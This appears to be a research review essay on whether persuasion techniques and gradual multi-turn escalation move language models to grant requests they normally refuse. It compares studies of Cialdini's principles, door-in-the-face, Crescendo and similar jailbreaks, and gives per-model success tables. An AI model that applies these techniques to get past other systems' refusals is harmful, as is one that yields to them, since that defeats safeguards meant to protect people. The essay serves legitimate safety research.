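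An escalation attack also builds up a record of earlier replies, which might shift a model's judgement even without any argument. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this with 12 models and 84,088 calls. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

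The bias score for an item is

P(r | history) − P(r | no history)

where r is the answer that dominates the history, or "no" if the history is balanced. The average score was −0.054, a shift of about five percentage points. Expressed in standard deviations it was −0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to −0.13. The shift was −0.36 for items on which the model had been most uncertain and −0.15 for items on which it had always given the same answer.

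Fifty turns had no more effect than five. In a follow-up with two models, it also didn't matter whether five skewed turns came at the beginning of a 50-turn conversation, at the end or spread throughout. However, in a separate measurement of one of these models, Llama 3.2 3B, answer probabilities shifted further between 5 and 50 turns.

The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit's summary describes a shift towards the answer that dominated the history, but by the definition above, a negative score means that this answer became less common. The average score after mostly "no" histories was −0.113, so models answered "no" about 11 points less often than without a history. They answered "yes" about 5 points more often after mostly "yes" histories, and "no" about 10 points less often after balanced ones. The examples of individual answers and the separate measurement of probabilities agree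 with the definition. On this reading, a history of verdicts made "yes" more likely whichever answer dominated it. The size of the shift, its link to uncertainty and its flatness don't depend on the direction.

The direction does matter for what Temkit calls assimilation and contrast. When the dominant answer in the history was also the expected answer for the test item, models shifted towards it, with an average score of +0.055. When the opposite answer was expected, they shifted away from the dominant one, with an average of −0.116. A general drift towards "yes" could produce much of this pattern. If a model becomes more willing to approve a good piece of code, that counts as assimilation after a mostly "yes" history and as contrast after a mostly "no" history. The borderline items, which moved most, also had "yes" as their expected answer, while clearly bad items hardly moved. The labels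 are therefore weak evidence that models show the effects Sherif found with weights.

The small average also depends on how a program classified the answers. It could not extract a clear "yes" or "no" from 7.09% of them, mainly long conditional replies from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, and it failed more often when there was no history. The average would shrink from −0.17 to about −0.03 if all the unclear answers had gone against the effect, and grow to −0.32 if they had all supported it. An earlier version of the program was biased towards "no", and correcting it made the estimated effect somewhat larger.

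In a check on two models, a history of unrelated factual questions had much less effect than a history of balanced verdicts, so conversation length was not the main cause. The earlier items were different pieces of code, comments or meals that did not lead gradually to the one being tested. The result suggests that merely repeating a kind of answer has a limited effect that appears early, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect when each turn builds on the last.

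### When arguments accumulate

Conversations that stay on one question can change a model's answers much more. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade them by presenting facts, the rates were 72.7% and 27.2%.

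Geng and colleagues also gave the models a task in which each choice implied a position, to test whether their actions changed. Stated positions shifted mostly in the first few rounds, while actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. Temkit's verdicts did not change in this way, perhaps because each round in Geng's study added new arguments on the same subject. The finding about actions is more relevant to escalation attacks, since an attacker cares more about what the model does than about its opinion.

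This experiment comes closer to testing refusals than the others, because half of the debate topics were requests that one model in the pair accepted and the other refused. But the published rates combine these requests with the moral dilemmas, and models could change towards either accepting or refusing. Geng and colleagues note that Claude 4 Sonnet often refused these requests and was then more likely to convince its partner that they were harmful, so some of the changes were towards caution. The experiment also left out requests that every model would firmly refuse, because it used only those on which models already disagreed.

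Models can change their answers without a persuader. Geng and colleagues had six models read political texts and then answer 51 survey questions. Grok 4 changed its answers in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5%. When the models did their own research on the same topics, the rates fell to 10.8% and 1.7%, apparently because the research tool gave them short extracts and summaries. Longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts. With progressive texts, any shift usually came early.

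The models started out giving mostly progressive answers, so the conservative texts were further from their positions than the progressive texts. The conservative texts still changed more answers. This may not be evidence against a latitude of acceptance, because the survey offered only two answers to each question, and a model that already gave the progressive one couldn't switch to it. The researchers did not vary a text's distance from a model's position separately from the number of answers the text could change.

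For two of the models, they also hid the sentences most closely related to each survey question, but this did not consistently reduce the shift. The models may have been picking up the general outlook of the text instead of weighing particular arguments. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026), MIT EECS reports a related risk, that a model may begin to mirror the user's views over a long conversation. Both effects could occur without the model accepting one position before moving on to the next.

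### The same arguments, judged by people

So far the comparison with people has relied on similar curves from different experiments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares people and models on the same arguments. The arguments come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion for others to challenge and publicly mark the replies that changed their minds. The researchers paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models then took the role of the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

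The best model, GPT-5.5, matched the person's reaction 58.9% of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, 53.9%. Guessing would have been right half the time. The models' Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the people.

These low scores don't by themselves show that models respond to persuasion differently from people. The models had no information about the poster beyond the post, and a person might also do badly at guessing what changed a stranger's mind. Chen and colleagues did not test people on the same task.

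The models' errors are more informative. Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. But people were more likely to change their minds when a reply used words that were not in the original post, while the models favoured replies that reused the post's vocabulary. For a typical increase in new vocabulary, the odds of persuasion rose by about 15% among people and fell by about 9% among models.

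The models' preference for familiar wording suggests that a message phrased in terms already present in the context may have an advantage with models that it lacks with people. It doesn't show that the models have a narrow latitude of acceptance, because a reply can repeat the words of a post while contradicting everything in it. An experiment on distance would have to control for wording, since an argument for a nearby position will often use more familiar words.

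The models' judgements also depended on the role they played. Chen and colleagues found that all eight predicted less persuasion when judging the poster's reaction as outside observers than when playing the poster. In the poster's role, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted many unsuccessful replies, but as an observer it wrongly dismissed many successful ones. People usually err in the other direction, thinking that persuasion affects others more than themselves. A model's apparent latitude may therefore vary with its role, even when the argument stays the same.

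### Does the latitude move?

Gradual persuasion requires a model's latitude to move with its position. Wang and Koch's experiment can't show whether this happens, because every trial started from the model's original answer and contained only one argument.

Whether the latitude moves with the model's answer would make a large difference. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 starts at an average of 2 and moves 46% of the way toward any argument two points above its current average. If its latitude moves fully with its answer, four such arguments in a row would take it to about 5.7, while a single argument for 7 would take it to only 2.6. If the latitude stays around 2, the later arguments would soon be too far from 2 to have much effect.

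The latitude can move only if each new answer becomes the starting point for the next judgement. The planted answers offer some evidence that this can happen in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-2.5, which usually adopted a position once the context attributed it to them. The other models usually did not. But an answer that a model has just given and defended in its own words may influence it more than a planted digit does.

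A direct test would use an argument to move a model from 2 to 4, then present an argument for 6. One comparison group would start at 2 and read only the argument for 6. Another would read both arguments without answering in between, which would show whether the extra material matters more than the intermediate answer. Asking for the model's position may itself change the result, so the researcher would have to choose carefully when to ask. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* examines this problem and finds that the order of evidence affects many models differently from people, and that order effects are stronger in newer models than in their predecessors.

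The exceptions in Wang and Koch's data also suggest a way to test the link to escalation attacks. Qwen-2.5 closed nearly the same share of the gap at every distance, so one distant argument should move it further than a nearby one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 should respond better to small steps. If a latitude of acceptance explains why escalation works and applies to refusals as well as opinions, gradual requests should have a much greater advantage over direct ones with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with Qwen-2.5.

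## Do human request techniques work on models?

Wang and Koch's moral dilemmas gave the models nothing to refuse. Two large studies from 2026 tried human request techniques on requests that models do refuse. In the first, seven techniques all raised compliance in three models. In the second, door-in-the-face raised compliance in some models and lowered it in others.

### Seven principles of persuasion

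Robert Cialdini, who introduced door-in-the-face, later grouped persuasion techniques under seven principles: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (following what others do) and unity (a sense of shared identity). He also worked on the first study. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested all seven principles on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with each model reasoning before it replied.

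For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt without it that was similar in length, tone and context. They combined these prompts with six objectionable requests and ran 500 conversations per combination, 126,000 in total. A judge model rated each reply as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two human raters (rank correlation about 0.73). Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the prompts that used a principle. These rates include partial compliance, according to Dolan (2026) in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*.

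| Principle | Control | With the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose for every principle in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Commitment had the largest effect, but the other six principles together still raised compliance from about 34% to 46%.

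The control rates range from 19% to 57%, although the six requests were always the same. The background wording that a control shared with its treatment apparently made more difference than most of the principles did. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle.

The researchers also ran a pilot and kept only requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes granted. This is a sensible way to detect persuasion, but it means that the 16-point rise was measured only on borderline requests. Models may be much harder to persuade on requests they always refuse, as Temkit's experiment with verdicts also suggests.

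Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), a preliminary study of GPT-4o mini in which the same seven principles raised compliance from 33% to 72% over 28,000 conversations. The researchers attribute the smaller effect in 2026 to reasoning models' greater resistance and the earlier study's easier request. Because the models and the request both changed, the comparison doesn't show how much more resistant the newer models are. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models sometimes detect a tactic, and that compliance then drops sharply.

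### The "parahuman" explanation

Meincke and colleagues call these responses "parahuman", meaning that models react to social pressure much as people do, without having human experiences or motives. They suggest two causes. Training text contains many examples of people deferring to experts, returning favours and keeping commitments. Human raters then reward replies that seem polite and cooperative, which may also teach models to yield to the same pressures as a polite person. The researchers consider this the most plausible explanation but have not tested it.

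One detail from the interview with Dolan fits the first cause. A model became more likely to do something when told that a survey of people favoured it, but not when told that a survey of AIs did. Human writing has many examples of people following other people and few of anyone following a poll of AIs. But the model may also have treated human opinion as better evidence, which would be reasonable and not a distinctly human tendency.

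Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, says the vulnerability may be a broad feature of language models, because models from three companies all showed it. It also reports that the effect can be uneven. In one experiment, an appeal to unity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, while the average rise for unity was 22 points.

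### What else did the commitment treatment change?

Of the seven treatments, commitment is the closest to an escalation attack. It uses a foot-in-the-door sequence, where the model first grants an easier related request and then receives the objectionable one. In the control, the model receives only the objectionable request.

The treatment therefore adds an exchange on a related subject, including a compliant reply. A model could comply more often because it continues the pattern of that reply, or because the subject already appears in the conversation, even if it has no tendency to honour commitments. To isolate commitment, the control would need an equally long exchange on the same subject in which the model granted no request. Jordan also describes the earlier compliance as scripted. If the researchers supplied the first reply, the models had not committed to anything, although Wang and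 Koch found, by planting answers, that some models treat such text as their own.

The scarcity control in the preliminary study happened to test whether a promise to help is enough to make a model comply. In an earlier turn, GPT-4o mini said it would gladly help with an unspecified task. It then granted the objectionable request 13% of the time, compared with 19% when it received the same request with no earlier exchange. After granting a very similar request, it complied 100% of the time. The similar example seems to have mattered more than the agreement to help, but this is only suggestive because the prompts differed in other ways.

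The models' response to this sequence also differs from what the human evidence predicts. The sequence has a single requester and no pause between requests. Chartrand and colleagues found that under these conditions a small first request makes people less likely to agree to the next one, but the models' compliance rose by 36 points.

### Asking for too much first

The second study tested door-in-the-face. Earlier work on models had mostly imitated the technique within a single message, so the model never refused anything. Jordan made nine models refuse a large request before asking for a smaller one.

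All 60 small requests asked for one critical opinion about a class of real institutions, such as airlines or advertising agencies. The large version asked for a ranking of the whole class, presented as objective fact, along with a dismissal of anyone who disagreed. Each conversation ended with the small request, and only the earlier turn varied:

- in the direct condition, there was no earlier turn;
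- in the warm-up condition, the model first answered a harmless factual question about the same class of institutions;
- in the door-in-the-face condition, it first received the large version of the request, which it usually refused;
- in the unrelated-refusal condition, it first received a large request about a different subject.

Each model received every request ten times in each condition. Two judge models from other companies read each final reply, and Jordan counted it as compliance only if both judged that it complied. The table shows the share of small requests that each model granted in the first three conditions.

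| Model | Direct | After a harmless question | After the large request | Door-in-the-face effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
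| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

All of these effects are statistically significant except those for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The rise for Opus 5 is slightly larger than the one Cialdini and colleagues found in people in 1975, and far larger than the average in later human studies. Several other models showed equally clear effects in the opposite direction.

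General ability does not explain the split. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5 but gained less, and the most capable OpenAI and Google models in the experiment both fell. Jordan concludes that the effect depends on the company and model family, which fits the results but doesn't explain them. All four models with a significant gain came from Anthropic, but so did Haiku 4.5, which fell by 16 points.

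The choice of requests could have favoured Opus 5, because Jordan kept only those that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. A fresh measurement of the direct condition guards against the simplest form of this problem, a chance run of refusals during selection. Gemini 3.1 Pro also started from nearly the same rate as Opus 5 and fell almost to zero. Still, all 60 requests follow one pattern, and requests chosen because they were borderline for another model might give a different ranking.

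These requests did not serve a good cause, so the human studies predict little or no effect, which is roughly what GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed. Those studies give no reason to expect a 36-point rise in one model and a 23-point fall in another on the same requests.

### A harmless question that makes things worse

In the warm-up condition, where models answered a harmless question first, compliance fell in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. This may be more important than the main result for anyone studying escalation, because it is hard to reconcile with any theory in which granting one small request makes a model more willing to grant the next.

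The contrast is clearest for GPT-5 mini, because Jordan and Meincke's team used the same version. The commitment treatment used by Meincke's team raised the model's compliance from 32.7% to 65.8%. In Jordan's warm-up condition, compliance dropped from 46.0% to 11.5%. In both cases, the model had just answered a question on a related subject.

The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. In the commitment treatment, the first request was an easier version of the objectionable one, so the model's first reply was an example of what the user wanted next. In the warm-up, the model gave neutral facts and then had to give a harsh opinion. If a model tends to continue in the style of its earlier replies, the commitment treatment should make compliance more likely and the warm-up should make it less likely. For people, the two requests don't seem to need to be as similar, judging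 by Freedman and Fraser's petition about California's beauty.

The warm-up result also shows that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. If Jordan had compared door-in-the-face with the warm-up condition instead of the direct request, the technique would have appeared to work on all nine models.

### How far does a refusal reach?

Jordan explains the door-in-the-face results by a model's consistency with its own previous turn. On this reading, the model continues to follow the policy expressed in its refusal, which rules out some smaller requests but not others. If a model declines to rank every airline because no such ranking could be objective, it can still offer one hedged opinion without contradicting itself. But if it declines to write something that could do harm, the same refusal applies to a shorter version.

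This would help explain why the technique failed on more ordinary refusals. In a second experiment, six models received public benchmark requests that they sometimes refused. No model gained significantly from door-in-the-face. The largest gain was 4 points, for GPT-5 mini, and Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points. Most of the refused benchmark requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code, while the 60 opinion requests were only for a judgement.

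To test whether this difference mattered, Jordan had 265 refused requests for usable material rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions on all four tries, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference. This is strong evidence that the models refused the original requests because of what the user wanted to receive, not because of the topic. Rewriting a request this way doesn't bypass the refusal, because the user gets an explanation instead of the material.

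The evidence for the role of the model's own refusal is weaker. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals of the large request by offering to do something else, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. In the benchmark data, the small request succeeded far more often when such an offer already covered it, as the consistency reading predicts. But the association disappeared after controlling for the content of the request and whether the model had really refused the large version. The offer may therefore be a sign that the request was acceptable to the model anyway. To test this, Jordan suggests planting the same refusal with and without an offer.

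The unrelated-refusal condition supports one part of the human account, that the second request has to be a retreat from the first. All nine models complied more often after the large version of the same request than after an equally extreme request about something else, and the difference was significant in seven. However, the unrelated request also changed the subject, and no condition put a harmless question on an unrelated subject first, so some of the difference could come from the change of subject alone.

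Consistency also doesn't explain why an unrelated refusal made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more compliant but made five other models less so. Jordan explains this by adding a second component, a reaction to past refusals that differs between model families. With a separate component for each family, the explanation could fit almost any results, so it needs a prediction about an untested model. Detecting the tactic probably didn't cause the drop in compliance, because none of the 5,400 replies in the door-in-the-face condition mentioned a persuasion technique.

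### Does GPT-4o have cognitive dissonance?

A model can be consistent with its previous reply simply because that reply is in its context. Some researchers have argued that models have something closer to the human motive for consistency. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted the induced-compliance experiment for GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for Vladimir Putin, against him, or on an unrelated subject, and then answered four questions rating him as a leader. The researchers told it to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge.

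In the first study, of 150 conversations, the ratings moved strongly towards whichever essay the model had written. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this alone shows little, because a flattering essay in the context could make later flattering text more probable. Their second study, of 900 conversations, therefore varied whether the model seemed to have a choice. Some prompts ordered it to write a particular essay, while others told it to choose freely but added that one kind would be more useful.

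The ratings moved in both cases, but about a third further when the model had a nominal choice. Compared with the matching control group, a favourable essay raised them by 0.95 standard deviations under orders and 1.24 with a choice, while an unfavourable essay lowered them by 0.81 under orders and 1.09 with a choice. Differences in the essays did not seem to explain the effect of choice, which remained after the researchers controlled for another model's ratings of the essays' quality and tone. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had developed a functional analogue of a human sense of self, but stressed that this did not imply consciousness.

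Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) disagreed in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first study three times and in some conditions supplied the essay in the user's message. The ratings shifted towards the essay's position whether GPT-4o or the user had provided it. Dissonance is supposed to come from one's own behaviour, so it can't explain a shift caused by somebody else's essay.

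This convincingly answers the first study, but Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the choice experiment. They argue more generally that small changes in wording can have large, arbitrary effects on a model, and the prompts with and without a choice did differ in wording. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr's team rejected the charge that they had treated the model as human and presented new data that they said invalidated the letter's evidence.

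Other experiments suggest that authorship can matter, even if it made no obvious difference to the essays. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer it could see, but stopped doing so when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model. Wang and Koch found a similar difference in some of their models. In both experiments, though, a label in the context was enough to produce the effect, so a model can respond to text marked as its own without having a self to protect.

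The choice effect is more surprising given the large replication by Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, in which people's attitudes shifted just as much without a choice. Lehr and colleagues regarded GPT-4o's shift without a choice as untypical of humans, but people in the replication also shifted without one. GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice fits the textbook theory better than it fits the replication. The model may have learned how people are expected to behave in such experiments, since its training data probably included many descriptions of them.

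### When the model knows the experiment

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested this possibility with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people hear several others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. About a third of their answers follow the group. Bose gave three open models the same task, presenting it either as a routine exercise or as a replication of Asch's experiment.

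When presented as a routine exercise, the task produced no conformity in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When the prompt named the experiment, the model followed the group 83.3% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. When the prompt named the experiment but replaced the familiar lines with invented symbols, the rate was 39.2%. Two Llama models had conformity rates near zero in every version. The results show that a model can produce a famous human effect for reasons unrelated to social pressure. They don't prove that gpt-oss-120B was imitating remembered results, because the name may have worked as an instruction to conform.

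Bose also tested other biases and never observed the sunk-cost effect, a tendency to continue a project because of what one has already spent on it. Anchoring was absent for familiar facts but almost total for invented quantities, where the anchor was the only information available. Adding a sentence that described the model as agreeable or sceptical weakened some effects and reversed others. These differences are evidence against a single human-like susceptibility, but all the tests except those for conformity used only gpt-oss-120B.

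### One susceptibility or many?

The best evidence for a general susceptibility is that all seven of Cialdini's principles worked on models from three companies. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) adds some support. It measured how often five open models followed an instruction preceded by an influence phrase. The 13 kinds of phrase ranked in much the same order across the models, with an agreement score of 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings.

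That experiment also included a control that most persuasion studies lack, which replaced the phrase with meaningless filler text. Filler alone raised the average rate from 3.8% to 26.3%. Real influence phrases raised it further, for example from 12% with filler to 40% for Kimi-K2. The meaning of the phrases clearly mattered, but a comparison with no added text would have overstated the effect of persuasion, because part of the increase came from the extra words. The experiment used ordinary instructions, so the common ranking may not hold for refusals.

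Together, the two large studies strengthen the case for separate effects. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash responded to all seven principles in the first study, but door-in-the-face did not significantly increase compliance in any of them in the second, and it made Haiku 4.5 much less compliant. Opus 5 became much more compliant when the request was for an opinion, but less compliant on benchmark refusals. A technique's success on people, or even on another model, is evidently a poor guide to its effect on a given model.

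The "parahuman" label is fair if it means only that social cues can shift a borderline refusal and that models probably learned this from human text. It overstates the similarity if it also means that a technique will work on a model under the same conditions as on a person. Foot-in-the-door worked on the models in conditions where it tends to fail on people. Door-in-the-face backfired on three of the nine models, even though the main conditions under which it works on people were met.

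## What makes gradual escalation work on a model?

Meincke and colleagues tested a commitment treatment in which one easier request came before the objectionable one. An escalation attack makes several easier requests before one that the model would normally refuse outright. Besides moving in small steps, such an attack puts more text in the context than a direct request does, gives the attacker more tries, and may change what the final message means. Social judgment theory covers only the small steps. The other differences could raise an attack's success rate even on a model with no latitude of acceptance.

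### More tries

*AutoAdv* (2025) describes an automated attack that succeeded 86% of the time over five turns, compared with 35% for single-turn attempts. The paper attributes the difference to gradual steering and the attacker's use of feedback. But five turns may also give the attacker five chances to succeed. If a direct request had a 12% chance of success and tries were independent, at least one of ten tries would succeed 72% of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰). Real tries aren't independent, because a model grants some requests almost every time and refuses others almost every time, so researchers have to measure how much the extra tries help.

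Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, did this for five multi-turn attacks, using 159 harmful requests. They ran each attack first with its inventors' settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model, then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. The attacks had originally used different judges, so they also counted only the successes on which three judges agreed. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

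| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Small budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |

With both controls in place, Crescendo moved from fourth place to first. The smaller budget cut ActorBreaker's success rate by more than half. The stricter judging most affected Foot-In-The-Door, which Weng, Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025. (Their paper, *Foot In The Door*, is separate from the 2024 paper on cognitive consistency, which has nearly the same title.) The strict figures may be too low for attacks with a lenient judge, because such an attack stops once its own judge scores a success, even if the other two judges would not. GPT-5, from August 2025, resisted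 better than GPT-4o. The best attack against it under the strict conditions, X-Teaming, succeeded 25.2% of the time.

These results show that a comparison with unequal budgets or judges can be wrong by tens of percentage points. They don't show whether gradual requests beat direct ones, because all five attacks take several turns. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) makes that comparison fairer by allowing single-turn attacks roughly as many calls to the model as five-turn attacks. *MultiBreak* (2026) counts one attempt per conversation and still finds that multi-turn attacks do better, by a margin that grows with the number of turns. However, a different program wrote its single-turn prompts, so the wording also differed.

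### Long conversations without escalation

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested whether extra tries and a longer conversation were enough. They put 100 harmful requests to four models from 2024 in three ways. The attacker made the request directly, repeated it up to ten times with new wording after each refusal, or used the method of Weng and colleagues, starting with safe, related topics and gradually becoming more explicit. An attempt counted as a success if the judge gave any reply at least a set score.

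| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request added only 2 to 6 points, which could be due to chance with 100 requests, while escalation added 39 to 62 points. Repetition alone evidently doesn't make these models more likely to comply.

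This is weaker evidence for small steps than it looks, because the repeated requests left a series of refusals in the context, while the gradual ones left mostly helpful answers. In a separate study, *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that inserting a refusal into the earlier conversation made the model less likely to grant the same final request. Repeating a refused request may therefore have worked against the attacker. Ten tries in ten fresh conversations would be a fairer test of extra tries.

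A second experiment by Li and colleagues avoids much of this problem. Each conversation led up to one of 50 harmful requests through a series of questions already labelled by severity. Depending on the conversation, the questions became steadily more severe, stayed mild throughout, or came in a mixed order.

| Model | Rising severity | Repeated mild questions | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
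| Gemma-2 | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |

On Llama-3 and Gemma-2, gradually increasing the severity of questions worked clearly better than repeatedly asking mild ones. On the other five models, the advantage was at most 10 points, or five requests. All seven are open models from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

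Mild questions raised the success rate even without escalation. Li and colleagues also report how much each schedule raised the rate, and these gains imply that Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2 and ChatGLM granted almost none of the requests at the start. On Llama-3, mild questions alone seem to have raised the rate from zero to 46%, and rising severity added another 36 points. On Qwen2, mild questions accounted for nearly all of the increase.

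In the first experiment, by contrast, up to ten turns of refused requests had almost no effect. The content of the earlier turns therefore seems to matter more than their number. Temkit similarly found that a history of unrelated factual questions affected a model's verdicts much less than a history of other verdicts did.

### Rising order and the size of the steps

If a model's latitude of acceptance moves with its latest answer, the same questions should work better in rising order than in mixed order. They clearly did on Llama-3 and both Vicuna models. On the other four, the difference was between 0 and 14 points. Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that shuffling the earlier scenes substantially reduced compliance, even though the scenes' content and the final request stayed the same.

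The order of the questions could matter even if models have no latitude of acceptance. A series of rising severity puts the most severe question just before the final request, so the most relevant example is also the most recent. A mixed series may put a severe question first, when the model is most likely to refuse, and the refusal then stays in the context.

The Vicuna results suggest that early refusals play a part, because the mixed order did far worse than mild questions alone. If the severe questions had fallen outside the model's latitude of acceptance and had no effect, they would have wasted a few turns but not reduced the attack's success so much. Counting how often a model refuses the intermediate questions would test this.

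Li and colleagues then varied the size of the steps while keeping their number and the final severity the same. Even steps had the highest average success rate across the seven models, at 90%, compared with 71% to 85% for six uneven schedules. But the best schedule varied by model. On Llama-3, a schedule that paused and then finished with a double step succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 68% for even steps. On Qwen2, the same schedule succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 100% for even steps.

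The schedule with even steps appears to be the same as the rising series in the previous experiment, but Llama-3 scored 82% in that experiment and 68% in this one, while ChatGLM scored 74% and then 96%. Runs of much the same test can evidently differ by 20 points. The contrast on Qwen2 is too large to dismiss as variation between runs, but social judgment theory doesn't explain why a large last step would help the attack on one model and ruin it on another.

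### How much of the conversation the attack needs

Another way to test small steps is to remove some of them after an attack has succeeded. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, deleted the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. They defined the number of messages an attack needs as

H = the smallest k for which ṽₖ ≥ v − ε

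where v is the judge's score for the original attack, ṽₖ is the score after replaying only the last k messages, and ε is the largest drop in score they allow. In X-Teaming attacks on Llama-3.3-70B that had originally taken five turns, H averaged 51% of the original number of messages, or two to three out of five. For two-turn attacks the average was 73%. Since H can only be one or two in that case, about 54% of those attacks must have worked with the final message alone. A different attack on Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

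These figures probably underestimate how much history an attack needs, because each shortened version was also a new attempt, and one lucky success was enough to class the deleted messages as unnecessary. Even so, many of the attacks don't seem to have depended on leading the model through every step.

The earlier turns may instead have helped the attacker by showing which wording the model would accept. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this: success fell substantially when they replaced the part of Crescendo that writes the messages with the equivalent part of other attacks. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks on GPT-4o under strict conditions, write each message after seeing the model's latest reply, while the other three attacks plan theirs in advance. The human experiments on small requests mostly followed a fixed script, so they offer no comparison for this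 kind of search.

Some attacks depend on the earlier conversation. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that shortening it reduced compliance with the same final request. But keeping the last two scenes worked less well than keeping only the last one, so extra context can also weaken an attack.

### The same words after a different conversation

Deleting the history can also change the request itself. In the title of the Crescendo paper, *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, "that" could refer to anything, and only the earlier conversation shows whether the article would be harmful. To test the effect of history fairly, researchers need a final message that makes sense on its own.

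Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) used such messages in *Automating Deception*, a NeurIPS workshop paper. They created 1,500 five-turn conversations that each began harmlessly and ended with a request that named its subject in full. They gave seven models the final message both at the end of the conversation and with no history, so the attacker got no extra tries at it. The table shows the results for the 1,000 conversations about illegal activities.

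| Model | Without history | With history | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | +32.8 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | +32.0 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | +12.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | +2.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | −1.1 |

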